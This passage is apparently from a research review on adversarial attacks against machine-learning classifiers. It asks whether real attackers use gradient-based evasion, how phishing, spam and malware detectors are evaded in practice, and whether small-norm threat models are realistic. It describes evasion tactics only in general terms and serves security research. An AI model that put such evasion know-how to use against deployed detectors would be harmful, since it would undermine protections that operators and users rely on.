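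The rest of the driving software can also compensate for detection errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

### How attackers evade deployed classifiers

All of these attackers were researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers outside research use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its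 training data. In a small sample of the others, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion techniques known for decades.

Their other cases suggest why attackers might not use gradients. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and the verdict is delayed, so a spammer gets little feedback to optimize against. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

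Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion, but little of it comes from new observation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. It objects that researchers staged some of them without malice, and that it is unclear who would carry out such attacks maliciously. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion of network intrusion detectors, but it bases this claim on work by Apruzzese's group. It adds that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients or query it. This is a real obstacle, although an attacker can sometimes use a substitute model.

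Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. Outsiders usually could either query a model and see its outputs or had no access to it, and researchers studying black-box evasion often assumed far more queries than companies allow. But the conditions for evasion existed in practice, and an earlier study had recorded real cases. The respondents were recruited through personal contacts, social media and professional groups, so the survey cannot establish how common such conditions are across industry.

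### What the records can miss

A successful evasion is hard to detect because it looks to the operator like a normal input with a normal answer. The phishing study, for example, examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A good gradient attack can produce a confident wrong answer, so the study would have missed such a page.

A company that catches an altered file may not be able to tell from the file how the attacker made it, because gradient-based attacks and fuzzing can produce similar files. Fuzzing means trying random changes and keeping the ones that help. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but notes that a real attacker might use fuzzing instead.

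Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. If they noticed, correctly identified and reported 1% of gradient-based attacks, there would be a 37% chance that 100 attacks produced no reports. The absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks than against a few quiet ones. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answered that they could not prove it yet.

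An attacker who can get past a detector with an old trick has no need for a new one. This is a stronger reason to think gradient attacks are rare in practice than the absence of reported cases. But software that automates the expert work would make these attacks easier and more attractive.

### Do small norms describe a real attacker?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a limit of 8/255 per pixel seems arbitrary if attackers can use any trick that works. They directed this objection at defense papers that claim to improve security. They also sorted attackers by how much freedom each has in choosing an input, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

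| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | none found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match that must escape a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | a disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything with the required content | spam or working malware |
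| Anything at all | a mask used to unlock a stolen phone |

The usual research setting comes closest to the first row, but real video pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the loss in quality. The literature's favorite example, a subtly altered stop sign, is no more realistic as an attack. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

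Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it often lowers accuracy on clean images. Robustness to small changes also does not guarantee robustness to obvious ones. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget, but its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit. Drawing random lines across the digit also fooled it, with a median of six tries.

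Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissented on how to weigh clean errors against errors under attack. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and FGSM finds such errors very reliably. The right balance depends on how often an attacker is present. If a fraction *p* of inputs come from an attacker, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

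The same group's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. An ordinary network with 95.2% clean and, say, 0% robust accuracy is more accurate overall as long as fewer than about 15% of inputs are attacked. This comparison helps decide whether a defense is worth the loss in clean accuracy, provided the attacker uses small perturbations.

One argument for small norms, similar to that of Carlini and colleagues, is that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement, because an attacker with more freedom can still choose a small change. The reasoning is sound, but such tests can establish only that a classifier is vulnerable, not that it is secure, as the MNIST example shows. The argument also doesn't help a company decide which weakness to fix first.

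Small norms also give researchers a well-defined problem. Any image close enough to a labeled one should have the same label, so a program can score millions of altered images without asking a person. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM intended this as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. This had not happened by 2018, since the best defenses were trained directly on the small-norm measure and seemed not to generalize to other kinds of attack. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) had similarly recommended the subject as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term and that was hard enough to need serious effort.

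Small perturbations reveal what a model has learned, as they did in the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Of the reasons for studying them, this one depends least on real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues accept it, and ask researchers who have this motive to present their work as machine learning. They ask researchers who claim to improve security to start from a system that someone has a reason to attack.
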